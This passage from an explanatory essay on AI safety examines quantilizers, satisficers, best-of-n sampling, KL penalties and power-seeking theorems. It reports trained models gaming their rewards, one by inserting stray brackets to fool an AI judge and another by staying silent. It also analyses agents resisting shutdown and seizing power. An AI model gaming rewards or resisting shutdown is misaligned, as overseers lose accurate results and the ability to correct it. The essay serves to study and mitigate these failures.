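Taylor proved that, under certain assumptions, no other rule offers a better guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result and examines what happens when the assumptions fail. The true value of an action is its proxy score plus a hidden term for everything the proxy leaves out. The theorem assumes that the hidden term is never positive, so an action's proxy score is never lower than its true value. It also assumes that the hidden harm averages at most k over the base distribution. The agent knows nothing else about which actions cause the harm.

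In the worst case, all the hidden harm falls on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is t, the average harm is t × k, so the agent must cap t to limit the harm. Under a given cap, it gets the highest proxy score by raising the probability of the best action as far as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The result is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

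The guaranteed true value is the quantilizer's average proxy score minus k/q. Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.005. Imitation guarantees 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is the best possible here. A 0.01-quantilizer guarantees 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, the same as imitation. Designers therefore need a good estimate of k to choose q. If they choose q = 0.1 and k turns out to be 0.05, the guarantee falls to 0.45, which imitation would also have guaranteed.

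The bound is useless if harm is already common. When one ordinary action in five does serious damage, a 0.1-quantilizer could do serious damage every time without exceeding the bound.

Hidden benefits cause a less obvious problem, because they can offset hidden harms in the base distribution's average. Suppose one ordinary action in ten does great harm, another one in ten prevents as much harm, and the proxy measures neither effect. If the harmful actions score highest on the proxy, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only from those. MIRI's summary lists a similar weakness in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be as large as c, the guarantee falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q, which is 9c for a 0.1-quantilizer. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If only hidden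 benefits are unlimited, either pure imitation or pure maximising has the best guarantee.

### A relative cut-off instead of a fixed threshold

MIRI calls quantilizing a formal version of satisficing, but a quantilizer's standard depends on how the options rank against each other. Simon's house seller had a fixed level of $15,000. A 0.3-quantilizer that treated the ten offers as its base distribution would choose at random among the top three, $16,300, $17,100 and $19,400. If every offer fell by half, none would reach $15,000, but the quantilizer would still choose among the same three buyers.

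A satisficer is equivalent to a quantilizer if it draws actions at random from the base distribution until one meets its threshold. If one ordinary action in ten would pass, it is a 0.1-quantilizer. If only one in a million would pass, q is one in a million, and expected harm can grow a million-fold. A fixed threshold therefore guarantees a minimum score, but the risk depends on how difficult the task is. Fixing q instead limits the risk but allows the score to vary.

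A quantilizer also avoids the satisficer's trouble with unreachable targets, because some ordinary actions are always in the top 10%.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that differed from the true goal. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley and quickly reach a finish line, and the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot had to stay up and move forward, and the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. The third was video pinball, where the proxy was the game score and the true goal was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

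People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded attempts at the three tasks. Carey ranked the recordings by their proxy scores and trained neural networks to imitate only the top fraction. For comparison, one network imitated all the recordings, and a standard learning algorithm maximised the proxy.

The maximisers gamed the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved more of the true goal. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation, but those with a larger q gained little. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization beat the baselines, but it beat only the maximisers consistently.

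Pinball was the only one of the three tasks that met the theorem's assumptions, so in theory it should have suited quantilizers best. The shortage of data may explain why it did not. The theorem describes an agent that knows the whole base distribution, but these agents had to learn it from examples, and the top 1% of the pinball recordings is only about four attempts, compared with about 38 for hopping.

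### Choosing the base distribution

Designers of a quantilizer have to decide what counts as one option. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in a few situations, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizer treats each situation as an option. It visits them all, then picks one at random from those with a high reported reward and stays there. If at most 0.1% of situations have a false reward and good situations are plentiful, the quantilizer loses no more than about 6% of the achievable reward on average. An agent that tried to maximise reward could lose nearly all of it under the same conditions.

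The result depends on picking at random among situations rather than actions. Suppose 99 actions lead to the shower and one leads to an equally attractive kitchen. A robot that picks evenly among the actions ends up in the shower 99% of the time, while one that picks evenly between the two places ends up there half the time. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues warn against sampling from complete plans with high rewards, because many different plans may collect their reward from the same faulty sensor.

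Deciding how to apply a quantilizer is harder in long tasks. Suppose a disaster requires five particular decisions in a row, each of which people make one time in ten. The base probability of all five is 1 in 100,000. An agent that applies q = 0.1 separately to each decision may cause the disaster with certainty, because each application can make the harmful option ten times as likely.

The agent could instead draw one complete plan from the top 10%, which limits the increase to a factor of ten for the whole task. This is much weaker optimisation than drawing each step from its own top 10%. If the decisions are independent, only one ordinary plan in 100,000 has every step in its own top 10%.

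If the harm from each decision adds to the total, the agent can safely quantilize step by step, because the total also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. However, the harm may come from the combination of decisions. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records each choice as a one or a zero and later runs the record as software. Buying and selling are both ordinary actions, but the right sequence of them could spell out a dangerous program.

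A quantilizer is also arguably equivalent to a maximiser that can only use short plans. If the base distribution consists of random strings of bits, any particular n-bit plan comes up about once in 2ⁿ draws, so a quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ should do at least as well as the best n-bit plan. Conversely, a maximiser can generate a fixed list of random plans and pick one by its position. One of the first 2ⁿ or so is likely to be in the top 1/2ⁿ, and its position takes only about n bits to write. By this measure, a 0.1-quantilizer corresponds to a limit of about 3 bits, and one with q equal to one in a million to about 20 bits. If the equivalence holds, doubts about the safety of short plans also apply to quantilizers.

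The first half of the argument fails when the base distribution consists of human actions, because a destructive program may be short even though almost nobody would write it. The second half still holds, and it shows that a quantilizer does about as well as a maximiser that can choose only from a short list of ordinary suggestions.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models already use such lists. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Each draw has probability D(a) of producing answer a, so the system returns a with probability at most n × D(a). Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap on harm as a 0.1-quantilizer.

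As the optimality theorem predicts, the quantilizer selects more strongly under that cap. On average, its choice ranks above 95% of ordinary answers, compared with 91% for best-of-10. All ten draws miss the top tenth 35% of the time, and best-of-10 then returns an answer below the quantilizer's cut-off. Sampling is also a practical way to build a quantilizer, because it can be used to estimate where an answer ranks. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to match best-of-n answers without drawing n samples, estimates an answer's rank as the share of fresh samples that score no higher.

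Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how accuracy changes as n grows. A small Llama model generated n answers to each question, and a separate reward model chose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning questions, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With more answers to choose from, the reward model increasingly picked unusual ones that it scored too highly.

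The bound does not prevent this, because wrong answers are too common. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, then at n = 5 the bound already allows it to be wrong every time.

### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Much language-model training limits optimisation by another method. The model learns to earn a reward, but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

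KL = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / D(a)),

where π(a) is the new model's probability of giving answer a and D(a) is the reference model's. It measures how much likelier the new model's answers have become, averaged on a logarithmic scale, in units called nats. The best policy under this penalty makes π(a) proportional to

D(a) × e^(reward / β).

This is the exponential rule that Cross and colleagues and the SatisfIA project used, except that here a larger β means weaker optimisation pressure. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) show that the rule amounts to Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They find that without the penalty, maximising the reward collapses the model's varied answers into a degenerate distribution.

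A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. But a limit of 2.3 nats is a much weaker safeguard than a 0.1-quantilizer, because it restricts only an average, and individual actions can still become far more likely. An action with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 can rise to about 25% within that limit, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer would hold it to 0.01%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the same point about language models: tiny, well-aimed changes could alter behaviour a great deal with little KL divergence. It therefore advises against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise.

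Replacing the raw reward with an answer's rank restores a cap on how much training can raise that answer's probability. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward is the share of the reference model's answers that a given answer beats. With β = 0.1, training raises the probability of only the top 23% of answers. The share falls to 5% with β = 0.01 and 1% with β = 0.001. Because a rank cannot exceed 1, the formula implies that no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1 this limit is about ten, the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer, but the probabilities rise gradually with rank rather than at a sharp cut-off.

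### When the base distribution is only an imitation

So far the base distribution has described what trusted people would do, but in practice developers only have a model that predicts what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference can make a KL limit fail.

In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor of human behaviour must leave some probability for things people never do, especially things that are simple to describe, because it has no evidence against them. An agent trained for reward can seek out that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after an event the predictor has never seen, some policy gets nearly maximal reward with limited KL divergence from the predictor. The divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the event, not on how safely the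 people in the training data behaved. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

The problem affects quantilizers too. If people would never take some action but the predictor gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it as often as once in 100 decisions. The bound still holds, but only relative to the predictor's probabilities.

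To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation. They rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded and set a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5, and many of them fitted into one conversation. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because silence is easy to predict once it has become a pattern. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher could also change its line spacing to fit in more replies.

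Another language model compared the conversations and chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat version 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to raise an outcome's probability from 1 in 22,000 to certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who responds to a student with repeated silence.

This experiment is good evidence that a modest KL budget can permit behaviour unlike that of the people being imitated. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, which concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run exactly. It also did not test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple because they maximise reward.

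Their remedy is a more pessimistic predictor, which keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0%, the predictor gives it 0%. When the models' probabilities differ, the predictor's probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, no action gets a higher probability than the demonstrator would give it, so a quantilizer's factor of 1/q would again apply to real human behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor for a large model. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

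### What limited optimisation costs

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind object mainly that limiting optimisation uniformly reduces performance too much, although they leave open the possibility that some variants could do better.

Some of this cost shows up in training experiments. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format, and the other was a score from an AI judge. They compared a KL penalty with no penalty and with gradient regularisation, which steers training away from solutions where a slight change to the model would change the reward sharply. The table shows the percentage of test problems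 each model solved correctly:

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | AI judge, 0.5 billion | AI judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the fixed rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight percentage points and the larger model's by half a point. With the AI judge, the larger model trained without a penalty learned to get high scores from the judge by adding stray brackets and invented formatting tags, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. The KL penalty prevented most of that damage.

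Developers have responded by dropping the penalty where they trust the reward. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as examples. *AGPO* (2026) found a small benefit, with a score of 77.2% on a mathematics test without the penalty and 76.3% with the strongest penalty tested. But performance declined noticeably when training without the penalty went on for hundreds of steps.

The best answer to Shah and colleagues is to limit optimisation only where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues do this for best-of-n sampling. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so they lower its score. At n = 512 on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%, above the ordinary method's peak of 79.3%. On the hard reasoning questions, it raised accuracy from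 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and favouring typical answers reached 22.1%. Gradient regularisation also beat the KL penalty in every column of the table, so limiting optimisation does not always reduce performance.

These results come from small models, and the harm in them is a wrong answer to a test question. A quantilizer limits how often a rare disaster can happen if its base distribution is sound, but neither of these methods does. That limit is weakest when the agent must reliably succeed at tasks that ordinary people almost never manage. If one ordinary attempt in a billion would succeed, the agent needs a q of about one in a billion to succeed reliably. At that setting, a disaster with a base probability of one in a billion could become certain.

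## Whether threshold rules remove the pull toward power

A quantilizer rarely chooses a drastic plan if ordinary people rarely carry it out. AI safety researchers worry more about plans to gain power than about most other drastic plans, because power would serve almost any goal. An agent can make more paperclips or cure more patients if it stays switched on, controls more resources and keeps its options open. Researchers call power a convergent instrumental goal for this reason.

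The usual argument that agents will seek power concerns maximisers, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem that also covers satisficers and many other agents that do not maximise. The theorem counts against the hope that a threshold might remove most of the pull toward power, which is based on the idea that an agent that wants only nine paperclips seems to need much less power than a maximiser.

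### Three outcomes for Pac-Man

Turner and Tadepalli use an example from *Pac-Man*, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. They count staying alive as seeking power in the sense that it leaves two outcomes open, while dying leaves only one.

Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The six possible assignments form an orbit, the set of all reassignments of the same utilities. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under each assignment. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, and the last agent picks at random among all three outcomes, regardless of utility.

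| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Satisficer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| | | Average | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The maximiser survives under four of the six assignments. The satisficer is certain to survive under two, where death is worth 0. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits both pass the threshold, so survival and death are equally likely. No assignment makes the satisficer favour death. (A caption in the paper states that two-thirds of the assignments favour survival under every rule compared, which is wrong for this satisficer, but the theorem does not depend on it.)

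### Retargetable rules

A decision rule is retargetable if swapping the utilities of different outcomes can redirect its choice. When death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the maximiser chooses death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. The same two swaps work when death is worth 10, the apple 5 and the cherry 0, and the four resulting assignments are all different. Each assignment that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival.

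The theorem generalises this count. Let A be a small set of outcomes, B a larger one, and p(A | u) the probability that the agent picks something in A when its utilities are u. Suppose n different swaps each turn any assignment that favours A into one that favours B, and the results never coincide. Then in every orbit,

The number of u for which p(B | u) > p(A | u) is at least n times the number for which p(B | u) < p(A | u).

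Ties count on neither side. For the satisficer in the table, n is 2, and the inequality reads 2 ≥ 2 × 0.

The theorem applies to satisficers because their choices depend only on the utility of each outcome. If death has a 50% chance of being chosen because it is one of two outcomes above the threshold, swapping its utility with the cherry's gives the cherry that 50% chance. A quantilizer behaves the same way if its base distribution is uniform, with every option equally likely. With q = 2/3, it would choose evenly between the top two outcomes, like the satisficer in the table. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, so it also covers an upper limit on expected utility like the one Armstrong proposed.

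B must contain n copies of A, meaning that swapping outcomes turns A into n different parts of B. Containing more options than A is not enough. For example, going right might offer only two gambles, a 70% chance of the cherry and 30% of the apple, or the reverse. If utilities of 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes in any order, the better gamble is worth only 7 when death is worth 9. A maximiser then chooses death whenever it is worth 9 or 10, which is four of the six assignments, even though going right offers twice as many options.

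### What the count does not measure

In the Pac-Man table, the average chance of survival is two-thirds for all three agents. The same is true under any rule that always picks an outcome and depends only on utilities, even one that seeks the lowest utility. Over all six assignments, such a rule treats the three outcomes alike, so each has an average chance of one-third, and the agent survives in two of them.

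The number of assignments that favour survival is also a poor measure of how strongly a rule pushes an agent towards survival. The random chooser favours survival under all six assignments, the maximiser under four and the satisficer under two, but the random chooser's rule gives it no reason to survive.

The rules differ in how they respond to a particular assignment of values. The maximiser always survives if a fruit is worth 10 and death 5, and always dies if death is worth 10. The satisficer survives half the time in both cases. The threshold makes the agent less responsive to its goal, whether or not that goal favours survival. Suppose death stands for being switched off. Even if designers managed to give the satisficer a goal that ranks being switched off highest, it would still avoid being switched off half the time. In the worst case, where being switched off is worth 0, the threshold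 does not help, because both agents are certain to avoid it.

The random chooser also needs some skill, because it picks a final outcome and then has to reach it. An agent that pressed buttons at random would soon run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to grow with ability. They discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which far more situations are possible after the player leaves the first room than before. DQN, a learning algorithm, never learned to leave that room, so no change of rewards could redirect it to the rest of the game. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more effectively and is probably far easier to redirect. They suggest that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect, which they acknowledge is speculation. It is plausible, since developers want methods that work for many tasks.

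### From possible goals to actual agents

The theorem compares possible goals, but the danger depends on the goals agents will actually have. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. The theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement. Showing that designers who use judgement will still fail requires a separate argument.

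Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops this objection with an example. Someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but that does not show that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values, 18 of which favour a crime, yet the person is no more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same holds for an AI system that can learn values reasonably well from reasonable training data.

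Thorstad's 2026 paper focuses on a theorem about maximisers that Turner, Tadepalli and three colleagues published in 2021. The 2024 paper examines both that theorem and an older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of an agent that divides resources among regions of the universe. The objection about swapped values applies equally to the 2022 theorem, which uses the same kind of count as the 2021 one.

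The count also depends on how one divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem for maximisers implies that most assignments favour entering it. In the Pac-Man example, replacing death with three different dreams would mean that the agent survives in two of the five outcomes, so a maximiser would survive under only 40% of the assignments.

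One response is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to avoid. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see the dreams as similar and value them alike. In that case, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what the agent will do. This is a serious problem for the argument that counts outcomes, but less serious for the informal idea that power is useful, because an agent that wants real paperclips cannot make any in Dreamland, however many dreams it contains.

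Thorstad also separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people could use more money but would not rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. Only the third claim would establish a catastrophic risk, and a theorem about keeping options open falls far short of showing that it is true. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that people will build agents that seek power over the world.

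Thorstad's evidence about current systems is weaker. The language model GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. An answer to a hypothetical question reveals little about how an agent would behave with real tools and a long task.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) criticises counting arguments too, including the argument that training will probably produce scheming models because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. Similar reasoning would predict that a neural network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems must fail on other sums, because almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets the rest wrong. In practice, such networks do learn to add. In a footnote, Turner calls both of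 his own papers on power-seeking "irrelevant counting arguments". But he sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, which are the systems where a limit on optimisation matters most.

A more modest version of the idea survives these objections. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Thorstad and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, that power is a convergent instrumental goal in at least some sense. However, this may not predict much, because options often cannot be ranked by power until the agent's goal is known. A shipyard, for example, lets an agent do things that a laboratory does not, and vice versa. Tarsney finds that the idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

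Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Absolute power would let such an agent bring about any outcome, so the agent would rank it at least as high as every alternative if obtaining it had no drawbacks. A satisficer can conclude only that absolute power meets its target if any option does. If an ordinary plan also meets the target, the satisficer has no reason to prefer power or to avoid it.

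### Rules that look beyond expected utility

Turner drew a different lesson from the 2022 theorem, that the main fault is deciding by expected utility alone rather than maximising too hard. Any such rule is easy to redirect, so a mistake in the goal can lead the agent to almost any outcome. If gaining power opens up n times as many outcomes and most of them are bad, there are at least n ways to go wrong for every way to go right. Turner suggested building in a bias instead. For example, an agent that imitates people does not change its behaviour when someone swaps the utilities.

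Heitzig of the SatisfIA project replied that there seemed to be no formal proof that every rule based on expected utility has this problem. Heitzig added that the argument appeared to assume the agent picks at random among acceptable plans, whereas a SatisfIA agent uses explicit safety criteria to choose among them. The 2022 paper does contain the proof, which also covers rules with no random choice, such as maximising. But the theorem doesn't apply to a SatisfIA agent, because its safety criteria use information about a plan other than its expected utility.

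In the Pac-Man example, suppose the satisficer with a threshold of 3 always takes the acceptable outcome that leaves the fewest options open. It then chooses death whenever death is worth 5 or 10, as it is in four of the six assignments, and its average chance of survival drops from 67% to 33%. An agent that considers death first and takes the first acceptable outcome behaves identically. Search order alone can therefore exempt a satisficer of Simon's kind from the theorem.

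If the threshold rises to 7, only the outcome worth 10 passes, so the agent cannot choose a safer one and behaves exactly like a maximiser. The safety criterion therefore helps only if the threshold is low.

An agent can fall outside the theorem and still be unsafe, because the criterion also has to measure power well. Heitzig reported that the project was studying several measures of power, and that counting exactly how many states an agent could reach might take too much computation. Heitzig also described targets as potentially necessary for safety, but not as a complete plan.

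A quantilizer can also escape if its base distribution is not uniform. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off or resist in either of two ways, and that trusted people in its position would accept 98% of the time and choose each form of resistance 1% of the time. The table shows how often a quantilizer resists, depending on where its goal ranks being switched off.

| Rank of being switched off | Uniform base, q = 0.1 | Human base, q = 0.1 | Human base, q = 0.02 | Human base, q = 0.01 |
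|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 100% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Worst | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 10% | 50% | 67% |

The 0.1-quantilizer is a maximiser with the uniform base, but with the human base it accepts being switched off at least 80% of the time, whatever its goal. Swapping utilities can therefore no longer make it more likely to resist than to accept. This protection weakens as q falls and is gone at q = 0.01. Turner conjectured that the theorem also holds for non-uniform bases that give enough probability to the larger set of outcomes.

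Turner also warned that people would probably keep rerunning a quantilizer until it did something interesting. Suppose 970 out of every 1,000 ordinary plans achieve nothing, 20 complete the task harmlessly and 10 complete it by seizing power. Only 1% of the plans seize power, but they make up a third of those that work. An operator who draws plans at random and carries out the first one that would complete the task therefore has a one-in-three chance of choosing a plan that seizes power. Such plans have to be rare among the plans in the base distribution that complete the task, as well as in the distribution overall.

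## When many agents with thresholds produce a moderate total

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, alongside other companies' agents in the same markets and networks. Many satisficing voters can produce a moderate government, but whether many satisficing agents produce a moderate total depends first on how their choices combine.

### Average, majority or any one agent

Suppose several agents consider the same plan, and each approves it if its estimated value is above zero. The plan is harmful, with a true value of −1. Each agent's estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a single agent approves the plan 16% of the time. The table shows how often the plan goes ahead if the agents' errors are independent.

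| The plan goes ahead if | 1 agent | 5 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average estimate is above zero | 16% | 1.3% | 0.00003% |
| a majority approves | 16% | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| any one agent approves | 16% | 58% | 99% |

When a group of 25 agents acts on the average of their estimates, most of the errors cancel, and the average is typically a fifth as far off as a single estimate. Under majority rule, at least 13 of the 25 agents have to make the same mistake for the group to make it. But when any one agent can carry out a plan alone, every extra agent adds another chance of a mistake.

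Averages matter when the effects of many choices add up. If 10,000 agents control household heaters, and each heater's demand varies independently by about one kilowatt around an average of one kilowatt, total demand varies by only about 1%. This keeps the power grid safe, although some households may still be cold.

A disastrous option that attracts 10,000 votes in a million loses because elections depend on majorities. Majority voting protects people only if each chooser is more likely to be right than wrong. If a flaw in the proxy makes a harmful plan look good enough to 60% of agents, a majority vote among five agents approves it 68% of the time, and a majority vote among 25 approves it 85% of the time.

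### Ten thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%,

where p is each agent's chance of failure and N is the number of agents.

If the agents are identical copies that always fail together, the chance of any failure is only 1 in 10,000, but when one fails, all 10,000 do. The expected number of failures is one whether the agents fail together or independently.

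Which case is worse depends on how much harm a single failure does. If one failure is irreversible, such as the release of a dangerous virus, independent agents are about 6,300 times as likely to cause a disaster. If people can repair up to ten failures a year but not thousands, the copies are far more dangerous, because they exceed ten failures once in 10,000 years, while independent agents do so about once in 100 million years.

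Copies fail together only if they meet the same trigger and respond to it in the same way. Copies of a quantilizer draw their actions at random, so they can fail at different times if each makes its own draws.

A value of q that is safe for one quantilizer may be unsafe for thousands. A group of quantilizers can match the independent case exactly. If people cause a disaster in 1 task in 100,000, the 1/q bound lets a 0.1-quantilizer cause one in 10,000. Over 10,000 tasks, people would cause at least one disaster 9.5% of the time, and the quantilizers could do so 63% of the time. To keep the group's risk at 1%, the risk per task must be about one in a million, so the risk under the base distribution must be about one in ten million.

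### The unilateralist's curse

Agents can cause this kind of harm without malfunctioning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which everyone wants what is best for all, but any one member can act alone. The member with the most optimistic estimate therefore decides for everyone. They call the resulting excess of harmful actions the unilateralist's curse. For example, the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same, and his decision alone was enough to start a plague of rabbits.

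The last row of the earlier table follows Bostrom and colleagues' model. With a true value of −1, the chance that at least one of just four unbiased agents acts is about 50%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem on voting, a group's combined judgement improves with size if its members are usually right and err independently. The unilateralist's curse has the opposite effect, because the highest estimate in a group becomes more exaggerated as the group grows.

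If each of five agents had a veto, the group would carry out the harmful plan only once in 10,000 times, but it would also block an equally beneficial plan 58% of the time.

One remedy is for each agent to set a higher threshold. If the true values of plans follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread as the errors, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents should each require 0.54, and four should each require 1. The online essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that it is a mistake to treat the curse as a flaw of agents as such, since an agent that understands the situation can allow for it.

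To make this adjustment, however, an agent needs to know how many others could act and how independent their errors are. If the others are copies that reach the same estimate, the threshold for a lone agent is still correct. A threshold that was right when a developer tested one agent may be too low once the developer deploys thousands.

### Thresholds that depend on other people

So far, each agent has decided without watching the others. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models people who wait to see what others do. A person's threshold for joining a riot is the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person joins.

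Imagine 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 rioters. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters would drop from 100 to one.

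These thresholds differ from Simon's. Simon's aspiration level is a standard that an option must meet, and the house seller does not care what other sellers accept. Granovetter's people maximise utility, so they join when they would gain more than they lose by rioting. This happens as the crowd grows because each rioter is less likely to be arrested.

The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

where r(t) is the share rioting at time t and F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 people. With a standard deviation of 12, the equation gives a riot that stops at about four people. With a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone joins. The average person is equally cautious in both crowds.

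If AI agents respond to one another like this, testing each one alone and averaging the results would be a poor way to predict what they will do together. One unusual agent could also have an effect far out of proportion to its share of the group, by starting a chain of actions or by failing to pass one on.

### Satisficers in games and markets

In *Satisficing Equilibria*, Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002) observed that what satisfies one agent may depend on what satisfies another. They replaced the aspiration level with a comparison of each option's benefits and drawbacks. An option is good enough if its benefits at least equal its drawbacks, and no other option is better on one count without being worse on the other.

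*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) uses a standard based on rank. A group is in satisficing equilibrium if each player's action is among that player's k best responses to the others' actions. When k is 1 for everyone, this is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action.

An equilibrium in which players settle for good-enough actions almost always exists once there are many players. Pure Nash equilibria exist in only about 63% of games. But if one player settles for a second-best action while everyone else plays their best, the fraction of games without an equilibrium is tiny and shrinks exponentially as players are added. Pradelski and Tarbush also prove that players who keep switching to one of their top k actions, with k at least 2, reach an equilibrium in nearly all games with a limited number of actions. In some games, though,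 at least one player is always playing their worst response, whatever the players do.

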